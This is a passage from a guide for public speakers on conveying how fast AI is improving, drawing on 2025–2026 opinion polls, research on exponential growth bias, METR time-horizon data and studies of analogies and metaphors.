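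The Swedish average also combines groups with very different expectations, so a talk written for the average Swede would suit neither of the two largest. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted respondents by their pattern of answers. The largest group, 47% of respondents, was mostly optimistic, and about one in nine of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The next largest, 42%, expected both medical breakthroughs and serious harm, and about two thirds of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence.

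People agree more about whether AI will surpass them than about when. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 US adults on 14 April and estimated that 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, while 15% thought it not at all likely. In a US survey from October 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that people tended to see expert-level and superhuman AI as inevitable.

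On the Forecasting Research Institute's more precise questions, the public mostly expected less progress than experts did. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

### What the autumn polls asked

The national polls of autumn 2026 followed the September warnings from Jacob Coxon and others, and they asked much more about danger than about dates. Four polls from 2026 show how far the wording can move the answer:

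- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, from before the warnings.
- The research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the answers of the 2,064 Americans.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September.
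- The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% (of voters) |
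| Ipsos | October | There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |
| Public First | 13–15 September | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

A headline writer could report either 17% or 73% from this table as the share of Americans who fear that AI will end humanity. Both figures come from the same month. They can differ this much without any change in opinion because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% would not call it almost certain but might well be concerned about it.

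Questions about concern don't separate how likely people think an outcome is from how bad they think it would be. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about AI causing the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Some of them may have meant that they thought it was likely, while others may have meant that it would be terrible, in the way that parents worry about kidnapping while knowing it is rare.

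YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question over time. Concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Because the two groups now differ, a mixed audience may hear a warning as a political statement.

All these polls predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and none included a question about when superintelligence would arrive, so they cannot show whether people think it is near.

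### Belief, concern and priority

Beliefs about superintelligence are what people think will happen, how likely they think it is and when they expect it. Concern is how much the prospect troubles them, and priority is which other issues they would put it ahead of. People can have any one of these without the others, which is most of the reason AI can be widely feared and still matter little in elections.

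The Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, but respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*).

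In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue. By subtraction, about 2% did both, 4% named AI without thinking extinction likely, and 69% did neither.

| | AI is a top-two issue | AI is not a top-two issue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
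| Extinction from AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues. Of the voters who did put AI in their top two (the left-hand column), roughly two thirds had not called extinction likely, so they presumably cared about something else, such as jobs or data centres. Rounding makes the two smallest figures very approximate, and the 6% may have risen since the September warnings.

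Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until voters see it in their own lives. How the question is asked also matters. Someone who can name only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care and still think AI is extremely dangerous. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "unemployment", which a pollster would not count as an answer about AI.

Supporting regulation is much easier, because respondents don't have to give anything up. Even when the Quinnipiac University Poll named slower development as a trade-off, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards. But slower development is hardly a sacrifice for people who already want it. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace about right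 and 8% too slow, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. Later that month, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

People are more divided about a pause when it has a drawback they care about. Public First found that 44% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 supported a pause on more powerful systems, while 40% supported carrying on. Almost half thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

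Support also depends on whether a pollster offers "slow", "pause" or "stop". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll two weeks later, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose to slow down.

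Speakers who confuse these attitudes give the wrong talk. A speaker who reads that 73% are concerned may assume the audience already thinks superintelligence is near, and skip the evidence about when it might arrive. Another may read that 6% make AI a priority, assume that nobody believes the warnings, and spend an hour arguing for a danger that a quarter of the audience already accepts. A more frightening talk would not help a listener who accepts the danger but worries first about rent. That listener may be reasonable, since the rent is due this month and they can do little about an AI laboratory.

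A speaker who wants people to understand accurately how close superintelligence is should focus on what they believe about it. Persuading them to put AI above their other problems is campaigning, which may be worthwhile but needs different arguments and a different measure of success.

### Whether people judge AI by the product they use

Researchers often complain that the public judges AI by a free or outdated chatbot. This is plausible, but the polls offer only indirect evidence.

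In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens to compare AI's ability to think with the average person's. A third said AI was better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. They rated AI highest on questions that need factual knowledge, where 44% thought it was better and 18% worse. On complex reasoning, 33% thought it was better and 28% worse, and on creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% worse. For all three abilities, people who used AI a lot were more likely to say it was better than those who rarely or never used it.

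The comparison group affects these answers too. About six weeks earlier, YouGov (2026) had asked people to compare AI's reasoning with that of "humans" instead of the average person. Only 21% of adults under 45 and 14% of older adults said AI was better. Some respondents probably had experts in mind.

The link between using AI and thinking highly of it is only a correlation. Using AI may teach people what it can do, but people who already think highly of it have more reason to use it. Politics and age could also contribute to the link. Republicans use AI more than Democrats and are more positive about its effects. Younger adults rate its reasoning higher and may also use it more.

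Beliefs seem to affect use. Almost one in four British adults told the pollster Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the September warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Among 18-to-34-year-olds, about a third said so. People can be wrong about why they changed a habit, but if even some of these answers are right, the warnings are moving worried people out of the group of heavy users. A later poll could then find that heavy users were calmer, even if using AI had not made anyone calmer.

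Heavy use of AI doesn't go with any consistent level of worry either. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of daily users and half of all Americans said they were worried about AI in August 2026. The Rutgers question covered worry of any kind, so the two results don't contradict each other. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that frequent users in Britain also think better of AI companies.

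These polls measure how often people use AI, not which product they use, so someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes every day counts as a heavier user than a programmer who gives a frontier system a difficult job once a week. To test the researchers' complaint, someone would have to give a frontier system to a random half of a group and a free chatbot to the other half, then compare their beliefs after a few weeks. Even the first half would not have seen the systems that companies have yet to release.

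An accurate impression can also go out of date quickly, as Andrej Karpathy's low opinion of coding agents did. A listener who last tried a chatbot in 2024 may be correctly describing the one they used.

### Four questions to ask an audience first

Polls cannot show what a particular audience thinks, so a speaker should ask the audience. A small group can answer these questions in a few minutes, and a large one can answer them on a short form.

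1. "What would AI have to do before you agreed that it was smarter than people?" The answer gives the listener's own threshold, which the speaker can compare with the one in the warning. Some listeners will name something that AI has already done.
2. "What is the most impressive thing you have seen AI do, and when?" This shows which product the listener has in mind. A follow-up could be the question in YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), dated the day after Alpöge released his proof, which asks whether AI will solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. Someone who says "perhaps one day" has probably not heard the news.
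3. "Do you think AI will ever be smarter than people in the way you described, and if so, roughly when?" The word "ever" lets people say no, and the speaker should accept "I have no idea" as an answer. Pressing for a year produces a guess that the listener may then feel obliged to defend.
4. "How much does this worry you, and what worries you more?" The first half is about concern and the second about priority. If most of the room is already very worried but has no idea of the date, the speaker should spend the time on how fast AI is improving and how uncertain the forecasts are.

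## Presenting a rate of change instead of a present level

A speaker who says how fast AI is improving leaves the audience to work out where that rate leads, and most people's estimates are far too low. A quantity that grows by 26% a month doubles every three months, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is almost exactly 2. After a year it has doubled four times and is 16 times as large. Someone who adds the twelve monthly percentages gets 312% and expects it to be only about four times as large.

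| Time | Correct multiple | Multiple from adding the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 4 | 2.6 |
| 12 months | 16 | 4.1 |
| 24 months | 256 | 7.2 |

Adding and compounding give similar results for the first three months, so people who add have no reason to notice their mistake early. The growth rate in this example is close to METR's fastest estimate for AI, a time horizon that doubles every 89 days, which is growth of about 27% a month.

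Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage exponential growth bias.

### How large the error is

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue a rising series of pollution figures by intuition. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) summarised the result in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. People usually answered as if the exponent were less than a fifth of its true value. By that rule, a 16-fold rise would feel like a rise of at most about 1.7-fold (16^0.2 ≈ 1.7), which is even lower than adding the percentages would give. They also found that showing people more points of the series did not improve their answers, so putting more models on a chart of AI progress may not help an audience either.

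A critique written during the COVID-19 pandemic identified three serious design flaws in the 1975 experiment and argued that it did not show that the participants reasoned badly. A speaker should therefore not quote the factor of one fifth as a fact about human thinking. Later experiments with other designs also found the bias, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the 1975 experiment.

In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a dissertation on how people judge AI progress, Meikle (2018) asked 455 Americans to guess, without a calculator, how much a one-dollar deposit would be worth at various interest rates. At 10% a year, 61% of people guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. At 50% a year, 98% guessed too low for year 20 and everyone did for year 40. The correct amount after 20 years at 50% is $3,325, but the typical guess was about $40. The error was therefore worst for fast growth over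 long periods, which is what speakers usually describe when they talk about AI.

People do better at recognising exponential growth than at calculating it. For *The Coronavirus Exponential* (2020), Podkul, Vittert and colleagues surveyed 2,312 Americans that spring. About nine in ten of those who had to calculate the spread of a disease gave too low a number. When people had to pick the line on a graph that matched the spread of a joke by text message, 57% chose the right one, and nearly a third chose a curve that bent upwards too slowly.

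A calculator would fix only some of the errors people make about exponential growth. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer) distinguishes arithmetic problems, which a calculator can solve, from conceptual ones, such as not understanding what kind of growth is involved. Participants also greatly overestimated how accurate their answers were.

Even explanations of exponential growth bias can understate exponential growth. The University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* quotes Meikle asking whether you would rather have a billion dollars or the money from doubling a penny 64 times. He puts the second amount at more than 184 billion dollars, but it is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

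### Doubling times, deadlines and small steps

Speakers can reduce the error by choosing how they state the rate. Schonger and Sele (2020) tested this in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science, technology or mathematics. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others read the equivalent rate, that cases doubled every three days. Some had to give the number of cases after 30 days, and others the time it would take to reach a million. They were not supposed to use a calculator.

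| Question and result | Told "26% a day" | Told "doubles every 3 days" |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases in 30 days? (correct: about 1 million) | Median 15,000 | Median 256,000 |
| Share who underestimated the growth | 90% | 67% |
| How long until 1 million cases? (correct: 30 days) | Median 30 days | Median 30 days |
| Share who underestimated the growth | 42% | 21% |

Adding the percentages would have given about 8,600 cases, so the median answer of 15,000 was much closer to that wrong answer than to the correct one. Using doubling times improved answers to both questions, and asking for a date improved them even more.

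The date question is partly easier for a mathematical reason. An answer of 256,000 cases looks badly wrong, but it is only about two doublings, or six days, short of a million. People might also guess 30 days by luck because it is a round number, but the students did almost as well when cases doubled every eight days and the correct answer was 80 days. The median answer was 80 days for those given the doubling time and 90 for those given the percentage.

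Students who knew about the bias still showed it. Schonger and Sele (2021) further analysed the answers about case numbers in *Intuition and exponential growth* and found that more than four in five students thought most other participants had guessed too low, yet most of them had also guessed too low.

Students in the experiment also estimated the benefit of slowing the disease so that cases doubled every eight days instead of every three. This would have prevented about 985,000 cases within 30 days, but the median estimate was 82,000 among students given doubling times and 8,600 among those given percentages. When asked how much time the country would gain before reaching a million cases, the two groups gave median answers of 50 and 60 days, and the correct answer was 50. A speaker can likewise describe a slowdown in AI as time gained, which is much easier to grasp than the difference between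 two growth rates. If the doubling time of METR's time horizon lengthened from 89 days to 196, getting from 16 hours to a working month would take 22 months instead of 10, which the speaker could describe as a year more to prepare.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in March 2020 that tried to correct people's misperception of exponential growth directly. Participants in the first study guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the overall growth by 46%. This pattern suggests that they saw the growth as close to linear, rather than simply thinking the outbreak was small.

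In the second study, half of the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half made four intermediate estimates first, three days apart, so that each step was one doubling. Their final estimates were 2.73 times as large as the other half's, and they too supported distancing more.

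An audience can easily work through the growth in small steps. Starting from a time horizon of 16 hours, listeners can write down 32, 64, 128 and 256 hours. If each doubling takes 131 days, the time horizon will reach 256 hours in about 17 months. The steps have to match the doubling time, because monthly steps would require listeners to multiply by 1.17 in their heads.

### Tables and graphs

A table may show growth better than the graph speakers usually use. Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, ran three experiments with 1,565 people. The participants read a news article that gave five weeks of case numbers as a line graph, a table or plain text, and then forecast later totals. Those who saw tables forecast more accurately than those who saw graphs, but were less confident.

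In the first of these experiments, 400 of the 1,198 participants gave at least one impossible forecast, such as a future total below the current one, although a running total cannot fall. Fansher and colleagues excluded them, so the result applies only to people who understood the question. Earlier research on tables and graphs was also mixed. In a 1984 review they cite, tables did better in 12 studies and graphs in seven, while ten found no difference, but most of those tasks did not involve forecasting exponential growth.

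Exponential growth appears as a curve that gets steeper on a graph with a linear scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, such as doublings, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) compared people's forecasts from linear and logarithmic graphs. They explained both scales to 122 volunteers, then showed them 20 graphs of imaginary viruses over 20 days and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The vertical axis either fitted the data or ran ten times as high, as it would if the graph had to include a country with a worse outbreak. Forecasts from the logarithmic graphs were close to correct for the slowest virus and better than those from the linear graphs for the next slowest. For the three fastest viruses,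 the logarithmic scale had no clear advantage over a linear scale that fitted the data. People did worst with linear graphs that had the taller axis, which made the early growth look flatter.

Logarithmic graphs are harder to read, though. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed 95 students in Lithuania the same invented case numbers for three countries on either a linear or a logarithmic scale.

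| Task | Correct, linear scale | Correct, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on a given day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Predict which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

The typical mistake on the logarithmic graph was to read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it stood for about 300. Computer science students, who had taken much more mathematics, did no better than language students. A short lesson afterwards helped both groups, especially the computer science students. When forecasting a number, students with the linear graph guessed too low and those with the logarithmic graph guessed too high.

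These results explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies, because reading a value and forecasting one are different tasks. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report that even professional ecologists read linear graphs more accurately, while other researchers found that logarithmic graphs improved forecasts. A speaker who uses a logarithmic graph to show where AI is heading should write the values next to the points, so that nobody has to read them off the axis. One of the studies that Melnik-Leroy and colleagues review found that noise in the data also affects forecasts, and published AI measurements are much noisier than the smooth curves that Hutzler and colleagues drew.

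### One capability series in four formats

METR's 50% time horizons for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview show how much the choice between presenting a rate of change and a present level matters. This comparison excludes GPT-6 Astra because METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

The simplest format is a statement of the present level: "In early 2026, the best system completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours." Listeners learn what the system can do, but not that the task length is growing. Someone who heard the equivalent statement in March 2023, when the task length was four minutes, could reasonably have concluded that AI would not matter much to professional programmers for a long time.

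A doubling time gives the pace of change, as in "The length of task has doubled about every 131 days since 2023." Schonger and Sele's results favour a doubling time over the equivalent growth rate of 17% a month. A listener who added up the monthly percentages would expect a threefold rise in a year, when the true figure is almost sevenfold. But a doubling time alone doesn't give the present level, so a listener can't tell whether the systems are working on four-minute tasks or four-week ones. The 131-day figure also looks more exact than it is, because METR's estimate depends on the year chosen as the start of the trend.

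A table of dated values shows both the level and the change, so listeners can check the pace themselves. The last column below compares the horizon with a working month of 167 hours.

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon | Working month ÷ horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 2,500 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | 250 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours | 56 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | 33 |
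| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 14 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 10 or less |

The falling numbers in that column may be easier to extend than the rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when a series went down instead of up, whether they saw numbers or graphs. Even so, only about a quarter of the participants who saw numbers gave correct answers. The table's rows are also unevenly spaced in time, with 21 months between the first two models and only three between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so a reader who treats each row as one step will misjudge the pace.

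The scale of a graph determines which part of a change people notice. If one centimetre on a linear graph stands for one hour, GPT-4 is less than a millimetre above the axis, o1 is at seven millimetres, GPT-5 is at three centimetres and Mythos Preview is at 16 centimetres. The tenfold improvement from GPT-4 to o1 is almost invisible, and nothing seems to have happened until 2025. A working month would be 167 centimetres up, about the height of a person. If the speaker made the axis tall enough to include it, everything so far would fit into the bottom tenth, much like the effect of the overlong axis in Hutzler and colleagues' experiment.

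On a logarithmic graph of the same height, running from one minute to 1,000 minutes, every tenfold improvement takes up 5.3 centimetres. The early progress is as visible as the recent progress, and the points lie fairly close to a straight line. But on this graph a working month is only about five centimetres above Mythos Preview. Someone who doesn't understand the scale could easily think AI has almost reached it, just as someone looking at the linear graph could think it hopelessly far away.

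For an audience that has to judge where AI is heading, the experiments support using a short table with a doubling time and a question about when AI will reach a stated threshold. A logarithmic graph with labelled points is a good addition if there is time to explain the scale. The experiments do not settle whether a table works better than a well-explained logarithmic graph. Without slides, a speaker could say: "In March 2023, the best AI could do about half of the software tasks that take a person four minutes. Three years later, the best AI could do about half of those that take 16 hours. If the trend since 2023 continues, the task length will reach a working month by late summer 2027."

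### Why correct arithmetic may not persuade

Some people follow the calculation and still reject the result. Meikle studied this in a further series of online experiments about AI.

He first asked 213 Americans, in September 2017, to estimate when computers would be able to do 12 tasks, or when they had first done them. By his account, computers had already done four, including beating a professional poker player and scanning legal documents for errors. The median participant put all four in the future, and between 5% and 15% of people said that computers would never do them. This shows that people underestimated what AI could already do, but exponential growth bias need not be the reason, since someone who had missed the news about poker would have given the same answer.

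The next experiment did not support his expectation that the public would also underestimate how fast AI will progress. The median participant gave an even chance that AI would do most human professions as well as a typical person by 2040, while experts in an earlier survey had said 2045. For a computer that passes as human in an hour's written conversation, participants said 2030 and experts said 2040. People can therefore underestimate what AI does now without expecting slower progress than experts do.

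The experiment most relevant to persuasion had 802 participants in two groups. One group chose how intelligent computers already were compared with humans and how fast they were improving each year. The survey then calculated where this would lead in 50 years. For example, someone who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year was told that computers would end up about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants then rated their agreement with this conclusion from 1 to 7. The other group answered the same questions with chimpanzees in place of humans.

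Average agreement was 4.29 when the computers surpassed humans and 4.54 when they surpassed chimpanzees. Among people who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Meikle attributes the difference to motivated reasoning, believing what one would like to be true. The research was published as Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting*. The University of Kansas wrote in a 2024 report on the paper that people reject the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they predicted the growth rate themselves.

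"Reject" is too strong a word for the dissertation's figures, which show people in both groups leaning slightly towards agreement. One can also reasonably doubt the conclusion, because it assumes that intelligence can be multiplied and that growth stays constant for 50 years. Those doubts also apply to the comparison with chimpanzees, so they do not explain the difference between the groups. But people probably ranked computers higher against chimpanzees from the start, so the two groups may have judged quite different numbers.

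Two other experiments support Meikle's explanation more directly. In one, 639 people rated forecasts such as computers being able to do most human tasks by 2060. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain forecasts, 4.15 for those that included a benefit, such as the freedom to pursue one's passions, and 3.66 for those that included a harm, such as mass unemployment. In the other, with 909 people, agreement was 4.09 for forecasts with good consequences and 3.48 for those with bad ones. The gap was not clearly larger for fast growth than for slow growth. This suggests that disliking the outcome is a separate problem from miscalculating the growth, so a better graph might correct the miscalculation without making people more willing to believe a forecast they dislike.

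Surveys from the pandemic also suggest that understanding growth doesn't necessarily make people react to it. People who picked the right curve in Podkul and colleagues' survey were no more worried about catching the disease. Tranter and Vittert (2020), in *understanding exponential growth amid pandemic*, found that people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States who understood exponential growth better were no more likely to practise distancing. Podkul and colleagues also cite a study by Sevi and colleagues in which the choice of graph did not change support for confinement. Lammers and colleagues did find an effect on support, and their evidence is stronger than that of the two surveys because they assigned the explanations at random. But they were proposing something people could do that week, and few listeners have a comparable way to act on a forecast about superintelligence.

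If a listener accepts each step of the calculation and still doesn't believe the answer, repeating it will not help. The speaker should instead ask which assumption they doubt. If they say that chips or electricity will run short, the speaker can discuss how soon that might happen. If they say only that the answer can't be true, they may be reacting to its consequences. The speaker can then separate the question of whether AI will be able to do most jobs from the question of whether that would cause mass unemployment, which warnings often combine. People may find it easier to consider the first question if answering yes doesn't commit them to answering yes to the second.

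### Showing an old model and a new one the same task

A speaker can demonstrate the rate of change without mathematics by giving the same task to an old model and a new one and showing both results. Written explanations often use test scores instead. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, points out that OpenAI announced o3 just three months after releasing o1, and that the score on the FrontierMath test rose from 2% to 25%. Actual work is easier to understand than a score because listeners can see what the old model got wrong.

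Demonstrations are also easy to get wrong, because models don't give the same result every time. Suppose the formula given earlier for Mythos Preview, in which each halving of the task length doubles the odds of success, also holds for older models. On a task that takes a person three hours, o1 would succeed about 18% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 about 80%. If each model has one attempt, the chance that o1 fails and Opus 4.6 succeeds is 0.82 × 0.80, or about 65%. In roughly a third of demonstrations, the audience would see no improvement or even a decline. A speaker who repeats the demonstration until the newer model does better, and shows only that run, exaggerates the difference. It is more honest to run each model ten times and report the number of successes.

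| Model | Date | Expected successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 8 |

One task like this is not enough, because the next model can improve only from eight successes to ten, even if its time horizon is ten times as long. An audience that saw only this task would conclude that progress was ending, so the speaker also needs a harder task that Opus 4.6 usually fails. The speaker should choose the tasks before seeing the results, because anyone choosing afterward can always find a task that makes the new model look brilliant or hopeless.

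Results from two models also can't show whether progress is steady or accelerating, since a straight line and a curve can pass through the same two points. Three models at roughly equal intervals are better. The speaker could show the first two results, ask the audience to predict the third, and then reveal it. Listeners would learn how far off their expectations were, which they can't learn from a graph.

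None of the experiments described above tested demonstrations, so it is uncertain how much demonstrations improve people's forecasts. An impressive result might even draw attention to what the new model can do and away from how quickly models have improved. Researchers could test this by showing one group only the new model and another group both the old and new models, then asking each group what next year's model will be able to do.

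### Extending the curve too far

Some people learn about exponential growth and then extend every curve indefinitely. In Lammers and colleagues' second study, participants read an explanation that cases kept doubling every three days. The United States had about 200,000 cases at the end of March 2020. At that rate, the total would have exceeded the country's population of about 330 million in about 32 days, so the rule was useful only for thinking about the next week or two.

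A time horizon has no such obvious ceiling, but the same problem arises. If it started at 16 hours and doubled every three months for five years, it would reach almost 17 million hours, or more than 8,000 years of full-time work. Nobody could time a person on such a task, so the figure has no clear meaning. METR's measurements from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview cover about eight doublings. Extending them by another 3.4 doublings, to a working month, is a moderate step, but five years of doubling every three months would add 20.

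A test score cannot exceed 100%, so it can grow exponentially only while it is small. The rise from 2% to 25% on FrontierMath is a 12.5-fold increase, and another like it would give a score of 312.5%. A speaker should therefore not describe a score that is already high as doubling.

The further someone extends a growth curve, the more an error in its doubling time distorts the forecast. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled every year since 1965, while Meikle describes computing capability as doubling every two years. Over a decade, the first rate gives 1,024-fold growth and the second gives 32-fold. Hastings-Woodhouse also extends the trend to other abilities, writing that, unless something derails progress, AI will eventually outperform people "across the board". That may be true, but a curve for mathematics or programming can't show it, because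 other skills may be improving at different rates or from much lower levels.

Expecting growth to slow is not always a mistake. Fansher and colleagues note that underestimating a rising trend may reflect experience, because many things that grow exponentially at first later level off. A listener who says "it can't go on like this" is probably right in the long run. The disagreement is about whether growth will slow before AI reaches the threshold in question.

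A speaker can prevent this error by saying how far ahead the forecast goes and what happens if the pace drops. To check whether the audience has understood, the speaker can ask where the trend will be in one year and in ten. If the trend starts at 16 hours and doubles every 131 days, the answer for one year should be about 110 hours. The best answer for ten years is that we can't predict it from the trend.

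## Analogies for speed and nearness

Most people are more likely to hear that AI today is like COVID-19 in February 2020, or like a train about to pass through a station, than to study a table of time horizons. Such comparisons can convey a lot in one sentence, but they can also make a threshold seem much nearer or further away than the evidence supports.

### How an analogy works

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) proposed that an analogy applies relations from a familiar case, the base, to an unfamiliar one, the target, but leaves out the properties of individual objects. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, students should conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. An analogy also leaves out some relations. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries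 over to the atom, because it helps explain why one body circles the other.

People then carry over to the target whatever is connected to the shared relations in the base. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls these candidate inferences and warns that they may be false. Gray and Holyoak (2021) advise teachers to build analogies around the causes at work in the two situations. An analogy for AI progress should therefore use a base whose growth follows a similar curve and continues or stops for similar reasons.

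Three questions follow from this theory, and a speaker can ask them of any analogy:

1. Which relation does it carry over?
2. Does that relation hold for AI?
3. What else will listeners carry over without being asked to?

Listeners who aren't given an analogy may supply their own, and they tend to choose by appearance. Gentner describes an experiment in which people had to argue persuasively about a situation that had the same underlying structure as a popular film they had seen. When the situation also looked like the film, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. Someone hearing about superintelligence may therefore think of a robot film before thinking of an epidemic, even if the epidemic is a better guide to the speed of change.

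### What experiments on analogies have found

The bathtub is one of the better-tested analogies for a quantity that people misjudge. Gentner and Smith (2012) cite its use by John Sterman and colleagues at MIT to explain carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The water in a bath keeps rising while more flows in than drains away, even if someone is slowly closing the tap. Likewise, carbon dioxide keeps accumulating after emissions start to fall, until they drop to the rate at which nature removes it.

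Australian researchers tested whether this analogy helped people work out what it would take to stabilise carbon dioxide. Among students, it improved the answers when emission rates were given in text, but not in a graph. Among the general public, it helped with either format, though graphs made the answers worse. A speaker who uses an analogy for AI progress may therefore do better to give the numbers in a sentence than in a chart.

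The evidence that a single metaphor can change people's opinions is weaker. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. People wanted to find the source of the virus and prevent its spread, and to hunt down the beast. The researchers then gave students a report on crime in an imaginary city. According to National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?*, 75% of those who read that crime was a beast proposed more enforcement or punishment, compared with 56% of those who read that it was a virus. In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the metaphor affected even people who could not remember it.

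In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) could not reproduce the effect in four experiments with 1,790 people. They added a version of the text that called crime a "problem". In the two experiments that also asked for opinions beforehand, people moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, whichever word the text used.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that people had come to see one of the five policy options differently. People saw neighbourhood watch programmes as closer to enforcement in 2011, but as closer to social reform by 2014. After recoding that answer, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found an effect of about five percentage points in the largest of the four experiments. Under the old coding, their pooled data had shown an effect in the opposite direction.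 In a new experiment without the ambiguous option, 61.0% of participants who read "beast" chose more police patrols over education reform, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus".

The new experiment is better evidence than the recoding because nobody had to interpret the answers afterwards. But its effect is less than half the size of the original effect, and about a third of the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment. Calling AI progress an "explosion" or a "flood" will probably not change many minds. An analogy that explains a mechanism, as the bathtub does, is more likely to improve people's understanding.

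### Early COVID-19

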